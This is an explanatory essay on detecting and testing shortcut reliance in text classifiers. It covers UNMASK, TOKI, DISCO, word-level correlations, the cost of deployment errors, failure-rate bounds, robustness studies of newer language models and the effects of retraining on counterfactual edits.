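Ravuru and Srivastava's system, UNMASK, tests patterns, which can be single words, lists of words, or properties such as the number of words two sentences share. It collects separate evidence on whether a pattern correlates with the label and whether the classifier uses it.

1. GPT-4o reads training examples without their labels, 40 at a time, and proposes up to five patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. One such line checks whether the second sentence of an inference pair contains "never", "no", "not" or a similar word.
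2. The system merges duplicates, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, looks for faulty code, which GPT-4o then rewrites.
3. The system runs the code on 5,000 training examples. It keeps a pattern only if the association with a label is statistically significant in one part of the data and again in a held-out 30%.
4. It selects examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label, and checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label unusually often on them.
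5. GPT-4o edits texts so that the code returns false but the correct label stays the same. Qwen3-32B labels each edited text without knowing the intended label, and the system rejects the edit if the two disagree.
6. The system computes the change in the classifier's probability for the associated label:

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text).

UNMASK confirms a pattern if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. The t-test compares each text with its edited copy and estimates how likely such an average change would be by chance.

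For MultiNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172, and the system selected the ten with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision. It measures strength with the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. For negation words in the second sentence, the odds ratio is 2.86. About 53% of pairs with such a word are contradictions, compared with about 28% of pairs without one.

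The table gives the average change for BERT, in percentage points, and the verdicts for both classifiers. The verdicts were the same for all three random seeds.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Δp | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Shared words exceed half of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
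| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
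| Words like "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative ones in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | Confirmed | No |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are", then "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Confirmed | No |
| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | Confirmed | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

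UNMASK confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa. Both classifiers had the same training data and received the same edited texts, so the data's correlations alone cannot explain why the results differ. The difference is clearest for the pattern that pairs "there", "was", "is" or "are" with "no" or "none". On 78 edited pairs, BERT's probability fell significantly (p = 0.0025), while RoBERTa's did not change significantly (p = 0.91).

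Ravuru and Srivastava also emphasize the last row, where the strongest correlation in the table failed the test on both classifiers. This is weaker evidence because the test had only 27 edited pairs and a power of 0.34, so it would detect an effect of the observed size about a third of the time. BERT's average drop of 7.4 points was larger than two of the drops the system confirmed. The result leaves open whether BERT uses the pattern.

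### What the UNMASK edits change

The system's verdicts depend on the edits. In one original pair about temples in Nepal, the second sentence says that they may not take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o changed this to "because this construction style is unknown", replaced "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may" with "Hindu and Buddhist temples cannot", and deleted "all" twice from the first sentence. The pair is still a contradiction, and the code no longer detects a negation word, because "cannot" and "unknown" are not on its list. But the second sentence is as negative as before, so a change in probability here would be a response to particular words rather than to negation in general. The edit also removed four overlapping patterns at once.

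BERT's lower confidence in the word-overlap results could partly reflect the difficulty of the edited pairs. Removing shared words turns a near-copy into a paraphrase, which can be harder to recognize as an entailment. Joshi and colleagues also point out that shared words often matter to the correct label. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the second sentence makes the pair neutral.

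A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 edits that the system had accepted. The edits preserved the correct label in 94 cases (45 of 50 for inference and 49 of 50 for toxic comments) and removed the pattern in 98. The five inference failures were subtle, such as softening "never" to "rarely", and all five would pass under a more lenient reading.

Even a few such errors could matter for inference. If a tenth of the edits changed the correct label and BERT rightly lowered its probability by 90 points on each, the average would fall by 9 points even if BERT used no shortcut, a larger drop than four of the nine confirmed ones. The actual effect is probably much smaller, since the errors were mild. RoBERTa is also a partial control for the patterns that only BERT used, because it is more accurate on MultiNLI and so should also have reacted to changed labels.

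Label errors matter less on the CivilComments data, where both classifiers did much worse on some groups of comments that mention a demographic identity. Removing a pattern lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 points, and an error rate of 2% could account for only about 2 points. UNMASK confirmed all ten patterns on both classifiers when it removed overlapping patterns together. When it removed them one at a time, it confirmed nine on BERT, all except interjections.

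Seven of the ten patterns concern identity or related social issues, and mentioning a religion, for example, does not make a comment toxic. However, the largest drop came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are relevant to toxicity. A comment may still be toxic without them but less severely, so a good classifier could reasonably become less certain. The test shows that the classifiers rely on these words, but a person has to judge whether that reliance is a fault.

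For sentiment, the system selected ten patterns each from SST-2 and IMDb, nearly all of them lists of opinion words such as "superb" and "terrible". Only 13 occurred often enough to test, 5 on SST-2 and 8 on IMDb, and UNMASK confirmed none. The average change was −0.26 points on SST-2 and −0.67 on IMDb. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because sentiment words express what the task measures. They also describe the words as correlations that the models "have learned to ignore". That does not follow, because a classifier that depends heavily on both "terrible" and "dreadful" will barely change its output when an edit replaces one with the other. A long IMDb review may also contain a dozen other signs of the same opinion. These tests used only BERT with one random seed, and the audit included no sentiment edits.

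Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the system cannot find shortcuts that a line of code cannot express, such as a topic or a style. They also acknowledge that an edit cannot hold every other property of a text fixed, and that Δp is an upper bound on what each pattern contributes, because the system removes overlapping patterns together. The statistical filter can also miss the word in SparCAssist's example. If "was" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, the system discards it before testing the classifier, even if an accident of training has made the classifier sensitive to it.

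### TOKI: checking whether the important words fit the label

TOKI, a program by Nguyen Tung and colleagues, starts with a correct prediction, finds the words that contributed most to it, and checks whether they are related in meaning to the predicted class. It gets the contributions from an explanation method such as LIME, which alters the text thousands of times and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs.

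To judge relatedness, TOKI first collects the contributing words from correct predictions on the training data. It groups them by the similarity of their embeddings and keeps the groups closest to the class name as keywords. For a new prediction, it finds the collected word most similar to each contributing word. If that word is a keyword, the contributing word counts as related. TOKI labels the prediction trustworthy if the related words have at least as much total importance as the unrelated ones. It takes a vote across six embedding methods because each has its own biases.

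The researchers compared these verdicts with human judgements or annotations for about 6,000 predictions. They also tried a simple alternative, labelling a prediction untrustworthy when the classifier's probability was below 0.9.

| Predictions | Number | TOKI's accuracy | Untrustworthy ones found by TOKI | Found by low probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews and newsgroup posts | 358 | 93.0% | 63.8% | 34.0% |
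| Posts about mental health | 1,945 | 87.8% | 77.5% | 73.2% |
| Hate speech | 3,306 | 93.3% | 66.1% | 60.5% |
| Six publicly available classifiers | 245 | 92.2% | 73.7% | 10.5% |

The accuracy figures overstate TOKI's performance because most predictions in the benchmark are trustworthy. In the last row, a program that always answered "trustworthy" would also score 92.2%. The share of untrustworthy predictions found is more informative, and TOKI missed 22% to 36% of them. For mental health and hate speech, the researchers counted a prediction as trustworthy if annotators had marked at least half of its contributing words as grounds for the label, and nobody judged the predictions directly.

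TOKI would probably flag a prediction that depended mainly on "was", even if nobody had suspected that word. But a word's relatedness to a class name is different from its relevance to the reference label. "Not" has no obvious connection to "positive", yet it determines the label of "not bad". "Terrible" is closely related to "negative", but it is non-essential in "a wonderful film about a terrible war", where replacing it with "long" would not change the label.

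The method also depends on importance scores that may be wrong. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) tested five methods of scoring importance by hiding the words ranked most important and measuring how far the classifier's probability fell. They trained BERT on reviews of musical instruments and tested it on reviews of groceries. Random rankings scored 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three of the five methods did no better, scoring 0.22, 0.25 and 0.27, while the best scored 0.51. One of the three multiplies each word's embedding by its gradient, much as SparCAssist's HotFlip method does to rank positions. LIME was not among the five. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using a method on unfamiliar text only if it beats a random ranking there, which a tester can check without new labels.

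### Should any single word inform the label?

UNMASK's results on sentiment raise the question of whether a classifier should rely on words like "amazing" at all. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a language-understanding task every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. (Matt Gardner also led the earlier work on contrast sets.) A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in negated, sarcastic or metaphorical sentences, and works out the opinion from the combination of words. Test data for this ability should therefore satisfy

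p(label | word) = 1 / (number of labels), for every word.

Ordinary data violate this condition because of how people write and select texts. Gardner and colleagues model this process as a person who starts with balanced data and discards a share r of the negative reviews that contain "amazing". Positive reviews then make up 1/(2 − r) of the remaining reviews with that word, or two thirds if r is one half. Collecting more data in the same way does not reduce the imbalance but makes it easier to detect.

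They measure the departure from balance with

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p̂ is the observed share of a word's occurrences under one label, p₀ is the share expected by chance and n is the number of occurrences. In SNLI, which has three labels, p₀ is 1/3. A word with 45% of its occurrences under one label has a z of about 2.5 if it occurs 100 times and about 25 if it occurs 10,000 times. With a correction for testing 28,000 words, the threshold is about 5, so only the more frequent word would count. Many common words exceeded the threshold in SNLI, and the two highest values for the neutral label belonged to "for" and "to".

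To see whether models pick up these weaker correlations, Gardner and colleagues tested an SNLI-trained model on single-word inputs. Words strongly associated with entailment raised the model's probability for that label by 14.7 percentage points more than weakly associated words did. The differences were 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The researchers caution that a model may treat a word on its own differently from the same word in a sentence.

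Eisenstein argues that these correlations should not all be treated alike. Reviewers on a new website could plausibly dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" to express disapproval, so a classifier that relies on "pizza" is more likely to fail there than one that relies on "amazing". Joshi and colleagues add that even an ideal classifier has to use words like "not". Such a word is necessary but not sufficient to determine the label, and relying on it is a fault only when the classifier ignores the words that interact with it.

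Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation with "amazing" is useful if the only goal is to classify real film reviews accurately. Their condition is meant for testing whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. For a developer deciding whether to deploy a classifier, reliance on "amazing" is therefore a smaller worry than reliance on "was", unless sarcasm or negation is common in the texts it will receive.

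UNMASK found no exploited sentiment patterns, but this does not refute Gardner and colleagues' argument. A logistic regression classifier that only counts positive and negative words cannot recognize sarcasm. If an edit replaces "awesome" with "superb", both counts stay the same, so Δp is zero and UNMASK would not confirm an exploited pattern. Yet this is the kind of classifier Gardner and colleagues have in mind, because each opinion word pushes the prediction in the same direction whatever the context.

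A test for over-reliance on a word has to keep the word and change its context, as in "It's amazing that anyone finished this film". If the classifier labels this positive, it may be relying too much on "amazing", or it may not understand the construction. Joshi and colleagues found that this ambiguity can have a large effect. They tested the larger version of RoBERTa on inference pairs with many shared words but no entailment. It correctly labelled 93.6% of the pairs from MultiNLI and 56.2% of those from HANS, which also require an understanding of passives and of words like "probably". A tester can separate the two explanations by adding a control such as "It's strange that anyone finished this film". If the classifier gets the control right and the sentence with "amazing" wrong, the word is the more likely cause.

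## From failures on edited inputs to a deployment decision

A flip on an edited sentence is a reason not to deploy a classifier only if four things are true:

1. The new answer is wrong.
2. Similar texts will arrive in real use.
3. The texts that the tester edited are representative of the ones that nobody edited.
4. The errors cost enough to matter.

SparCAssist's users judge whether the new answer is wrong and whether the edited text is plausible and meaningful. A plausible text may still be rare in real use, however. The tool draws reviews at random, which helps make the sample representative, but users then pick a sentence from the review, and Zhang and colleagues want them to be free to choose inputs that interest them. This is a sensible way to look for faults, but the chosen sentences may fail more often than the rest.

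If all four conditions hold, the developer can estimate what the fault will cost per month as

N × q × r × c,

where N is the number of messages, q is the share of them that have the troublesome wording, r is the share of those that the classifier gets wrong, and c is the average cost of an error.

Suppose an online shop receives 200,000 messages a month and uses a classifier to pick out the complaints so that staff can read them first. Testers find that the classifier misses many complaints written in the present tense. The figures in this example are invented.

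| Case | Share of messages affected | Failure rate | Errors a month | Cost per error | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare wording | 0.1% | 40% | 80 | €2 | €160 |
| Common wording | 20% | 40% | 16,000 | €2 | €32,000 |
| Common wording, few failures | 20% | 1% | 400 | €2 | €800 |
| Rare wording, dangerous products | 0.1% | 40% | 80 | €500 | €40,000 |

The same 40% failure rate costs the shop €160 in one case and €40,000 in another. A 1% failure rate on common wording also costs more than a 40% rate on rare wording.

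The developer could also deploy the classifier and have staff read all the affected messages, if a program can recognize them. At, say, €0.50 per message, this would cost €20,000 if the wording is common. It would prevent €32,000 of errors at a 40% failure rate, but only €800 at a 1% failure rate. For the dangerous products, the review would cost only €100.

The failure rate is the hardest of these numbers to get, because it has to describe messages as customers write them. To estimate it, a tester can collect a few hundred real messages with the suspect wording, have people label them, and count the classifier's errors. The tester can use the edited sentence to decide which messages to collect. The share of SparCAssist's flips that people reject is not a substitute for this rate, because the tool shows only edits that change the label.

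### What a clean result shows

Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A wrong answer proves that the classifier's decision boundary differs from the correct one near some test example, but right answers cannot prove that the two boundaries match, because nobody can label every text near the example. They add that ordinary test sets and adversarial tests have the same limitation.

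This asymmetry applies to the claim that a classifier is right about every text in a neighbourhood, which a single error refutes. Nearly every classifier would fail that standard, so one error is a weak reason to reject a classifier. Developers usually want to know how often a classifier fails, and a random sample can provide evidence that the failure rate is low as well as evidence that it is high.

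If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. For 300 trials, this probability falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For n trials with no failures, this upper limit is approximately 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, 95% confidence |
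|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

If the shop checked 300 random messages and found no errors, the month's 200,000 messages could still include nearly 2,000 errors. One error in the 300 would raise the upper limit on the error rate from about 1% to about 1.6%.

The trials also have to be independent. If a tester makes 30 edits to each of ten reviews, the edits to one review may pass or fail together. If they always do, the tester has only ten independent trials, and the limit is 26%.

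The limit applies only to the population the tester sampled. Suppose SparCAssist flips the labels of 300 randomly chosen reviews, one flip per review, and users agree with every new label. The tester can conclude that fewer than about 1% of the flips produced by this search are wrong, but this puts no limit on the classifier's error rate in real use. A classifier that misreads all sarcasm could pass this test, because replacing a few words rarely turns a sincere review into a sarcastic one.

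If the tool searched 300 reviews and found no flips, that would be some evidence that the classifier is stable under this kind of edit, but a classifier that labels everything "positive" would get the same result.

### The missing validation of the risk score

Zhang and colleagues present SparCAssist as a demonstration. They report no user study and no experiment comparing the risk score with a classifier's later errors. They leave open how many counterfactual instances a tester needs, and name a user study on this question as future work. They don't propose a risk score above which a developer should hold a classifier back.

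If users' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 100 independent ratings give the average a margin of error of 0.3 points. But a precise score could still be useless for predicting failures. To check this, researchers could compute risk scores with the same settings for several classifiers with similar validation accuracy, then count each classifier's errors on texts from real use. The score would be useful if it predicted those errors better than validation accuracy does.

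The same three researchers and Yumeng Wang later studied a related problem in *DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024). SparCAssist changes a word and keeps its context, while DISCO keeps a sequence of words and changes the context. It works in three steps:

1. It finds word sequences that are frequent in the training data and strongly associated with one predicted label.
2. It inserts each sequence into contexts that the classifier finds neutral, meaning that it gives both labels a probability near 0.5.
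3. It reports the sequence as a shortcut if the average probability of the associated label is then above 0.7.

In a set of film reviews, DISCO found 350 frequent sequences and reported 154 of them as shortcuts for a BERT classifier. One was "because he's", which made the classifier predict a negative review.

Four machine learning developers then judged whether each reported shortcut was a bad reason for the prediction. Their agreement ranged from complete, on a reading comprehension dataset, to slightly below chance (a kappa of −0.04), for an LSTM classifier on SST-2. The researchers attribute the low figure to very short sequences, such as "n't" as a sign of a negative review. SparCAssist's users have an easier task because they judge a prediction for a particular sentence. Still, the low agreement is a reason to have several people rate each edit and to report how much they agree. *DISCO*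 does not test SparCAssist's risk score.

### Do larger models remove the problem?

Most of the classifiers in the research on word replacement are small by current standards. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues tested more than 20 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as the smaller version of BERT. They fine-tuned 19 of the models on standard datasets and ran several kinds of robustness test on them.

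The best sentiment classifier scored 95.7% on the film reviews that Gardner and colleagues' experts had edited, compared with 84.2% for BERT in the original study. Other tasks were harder. On rewritten inference pairs, the best model scored 82.9%, about 9 points below its accuracy on ordinary test data.

Gupta and colleagues also used CheckList, a method that tests one basic ability at a time, such as ignoring a typing error or understanding a negation. In recognizing duplicate questions, every model had an ordinary accuracy above 89%, but each scored at least 95% on fewer than 45% of the 53 CheckList tests. Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off, and on several tests a larger version of a model scored 10 points lower than a smaller one.

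By 2026, large language models were much better at handling plain rewording. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions answerable with "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". They made four new versions of each question, for example by putting it in the passive voice or adding a double negation. Another kind of edit replaced a statement with its contrapositive, so that "if it is raining, the ground is wet" became "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". The last two columns of the table give the percentage of cases in which the model answered both the original and the edited version correctly.

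| Model | Original question correct | All five versions correct | Passive voice | Contrapositive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 98.7 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 98.7 | 93.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 94.0 | 92.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 94.3 | 95.9 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 99.7 | 98.6 |

GPT-5.4-mini answered all five versions of a question correctly 60.3% of the time. If it had answered each version correctly 98.9% of the time, independently of the others, that figure would have been about 95%. Most of its failures came from edits that require reasoning about negation, so a test that only reworded the questions would have missed them. But the questions came from templates, and ordinary messages to a classifier rarely contain double negations or contrapositives.

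When Gu and Chen raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort, its accuracy on the original questions fell from 98.9% to 92.9%. At the higher setting, it answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions about words like "all" and "some", and all 119 answers were wrong. Developers should therefore repeat the tests after changing such a setting, even though the model is the same.

Accuracy can also hide flips that cancel out. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words in front of benchmark questions. For each question i, they measured Δ_i, the change in the model's probability of answering correctly. The average of Δ_i is the change in accuracy, and the average of its absolute value |Δ_i| measures instability. If there are two questions, and the probability rises by 30 percentage points on one and falls by 30 on the other, accuracy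 does not change, but the instability is 30 points.

On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 2.1 points overall, but by an average of 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions, after a correction for random variation between runs. GPT-5.5 gained 0.3 points overall and lost 10.0 points on its worst tenth. The affected questions differed from model to model, and the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. One model's failures are therefore a poor guide to another's, at least for this kind of disturbance.

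*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) comes closer to text classification. It reports how often small language models changed their predicted labels on three health datasets when the wording of the prompt changed. Under one kind of edit, Mistral-7B changed its label in 15% to 38% of cases, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1-8B in 5% to 11%. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both changed about 19.5% of their labels, but Qwen's accuracy fell by 6 points and GPT-4.1-Nano's by 8. The study attributes this difference to Qwen switching more often from one wrong label to another, though it could also arise if Qwen corrected more of its mistakes. The share of labels that change therefore doesn't determine how many errors an edit adds.

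Some flips come from edits that users could easily make by accident. *perturber* (2026) describes a tool for making such edits. It gives a handful of examples in which a doubled space, a typing error or a confusion between similar words changed a language model's answer, but it reports no failure rates.

On this evidence, newer models fail less often under plain rewording, but they still sometimes fail. None of these 2026 studies measures how often a leading model changes its label when someone replaces one word of an ordinary message. A developer who uses such a model as a classifier can measure this by running it on real messages and an edited copy of each.

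### Retraining on the edited texts

SparCAssist's second purpose is to produce training data. What a classifier can learn from a flip depends on whether the edit changed the reference label. It can learn which words matter from "I hate this movie", labelled negative, and learn to ignore an irrelevant change from "I love this film", labelled positive. Most research on retraining uses edits that change the reference label.

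Sen and colleagues trained BERT classifiers for sentiment, sexism and hate speech. They replaced half of the original training texts (a quarter for sexism) with edited ones, so the amount of data stayed the same. They tested the classifiers on unedited texts from the same source and from a different source. The scores are macro F1, out of 1.

| Task | Same source, trained on originals | Same source, trained with edits | Other source, trained on originals | Other source, trained with edits |
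|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

In all three tasks, training on edited texts lowered the score on the training source and raised it on the other. A developer who chose by validation accuracy would have rejected the version that worked better on new data. Part of the loss on the training source may come from removing original texts to make room for edited ones. When Kaushik and colleagues added edited film reviews and kept all the originals, accuracy on original reviews did not fall.

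For sexism detection, the most useful edits changed words about gender, while for hate speech detection a mixture of edits worked better.

Training on edits that change the label did not clearly protect the classifiers against edits that preserve it, and SparCAssist looks for failures caused by this second kind of edit. Sen and colleagues also replaced words with synonyms in test texts, and they conclude that training on the edited data neither helped nor hurt. For sentiment, the score fell by 0.04 with the edited training data and by 0.06 without it. For hate speech, however, it fell by 0.08 with the edited data and by only 0.02 without it.

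*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains how training on such data can backfire. In its example, a caption describes two children eating pizza, and the sentence "the two children are eating something" follows from it. A worker changes "eating" to "drinking" to produce a contradiction. Every other word now appears once under each label, so a classifier that learned from this pair alone would treat only the verb as informative. It could then miss the contradiction in "the three children are eating something".

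They prove a version of this for a simple linear model, in which some features are reliably related to the label and others are shortcuts. If the edits change all the reliable features, the model learns to ignore the shortcuts. If the edits change only some of them, the reliable features left unchanged look as uninformative as the shortcuts, and the model ignores those too. Let μ be the list of average values of the reliable features for positive examples, scaled to length 1, and let μ₁ be the part of it that the edits change. Under the proof's assumptions, training with edits gives a larger error than training without them if

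‖μ₁‖² < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.77.

Edits that cover half of the reliable signal, measured in this way, would therefore do more harm than good.

They found the same pattern in real data when they trained RoBERTa on 1,400 inference pairs. The training set was either all ordinary SNLI pairs or 700 originals plus 700 copies that all had the same type of edit. The table gives percentage accuracy on test pairs with three types of edit.

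| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Pairs with replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Pairs with inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |

Training on one type of edit improved accuracy on that type and lowered it on the other two. This is a concern for SparCAssist because it only replaces words. But the effect depends on the task. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, training on replaced words improved accuracy on all five types of edit that Joshi and He tested.

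The benefits were also largest when there was little training data. With more than about 2,000 inference examples, training on ordinary pairs gave better results on MultiNLI than training on the same number of pairs that included edits. The edits also strengthened a known shortcut. Workers often used words such as "not" to create contradictions, and classifiers trained on their edits did worse on test pairs that contained a negation word but no contradiction. Accuracy on one such test fell from 57.5% to 49.6%.

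The edited texts need correct labels, and labelling them by hand is expensive. Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, warn that a small edit can change the label, as when "this movie is great" becomes "this movie is supposed to be great". In their method, people label about a tenth of the edited texts, and a second classifier learns from these how an edit affects the label. It then labels the rest, using the original text, its label, the edited copy and the first classifier's predictions for both texts. The method also favours edits the model is uncertain about.

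Retraining on these data reduced errors by 14% to 21% on six datasets from other sources, about as much as retraining on data labelled entirely by people. A classifier that had been wrong on 10% of new texts would then be wrong on around 8%.

SparCAssist's ratings could supply some of the human labels. With two possible labels, a rating of 5 means the new prediction is correct, and a rating of 1 usually means the other label is correct. Ratings in between leave the correct label uncertain, and with three or more labels, a rating of 1 does not identify the correct one. Asking users for the label as well as the rating would avoid both problems.

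### Testing a retrained classifier

Once a developer has trained a classifier on its known failures, those failures are no longer held-out data. The classifier may label "the movie is awesome" correctly because it learned that sentence, but still mislabel "the plot is awesome". In Xu and colleagues' retraining experiments, robustness to one-word changes improved much more on the training sentences than on test sentences.

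Rerunning the old edits also checks the wrong part of the decision boundary, because SparCAssist chose edits that lay just across the old classifier's boundary, and retraining moves it. The new classifier may have faults the old one lacked, such as the stronger negation shortcut in Joshi and He's experiment.

Before the first test, a developer can reserve some reviews for testing the retrained classifier. After retraining, the tester repeats the search on these reviews with the new classifier. Copies of the same review should either all be reserved or all be available for retraining. Otherwise, the classifier will be tested on near-duplicates of its training data. The tester should also include types of edit that were absent from the retraining data, such as insertions and negations, and repeat the ordinary test on unedited texts from the setting where the classifier will be used.

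If the new test leads to more retraining, the developer needs another set of unused reviews for the next test. The shop, for instance, could reserve a separate month's messages for each round and keep the most recent month for the final check.
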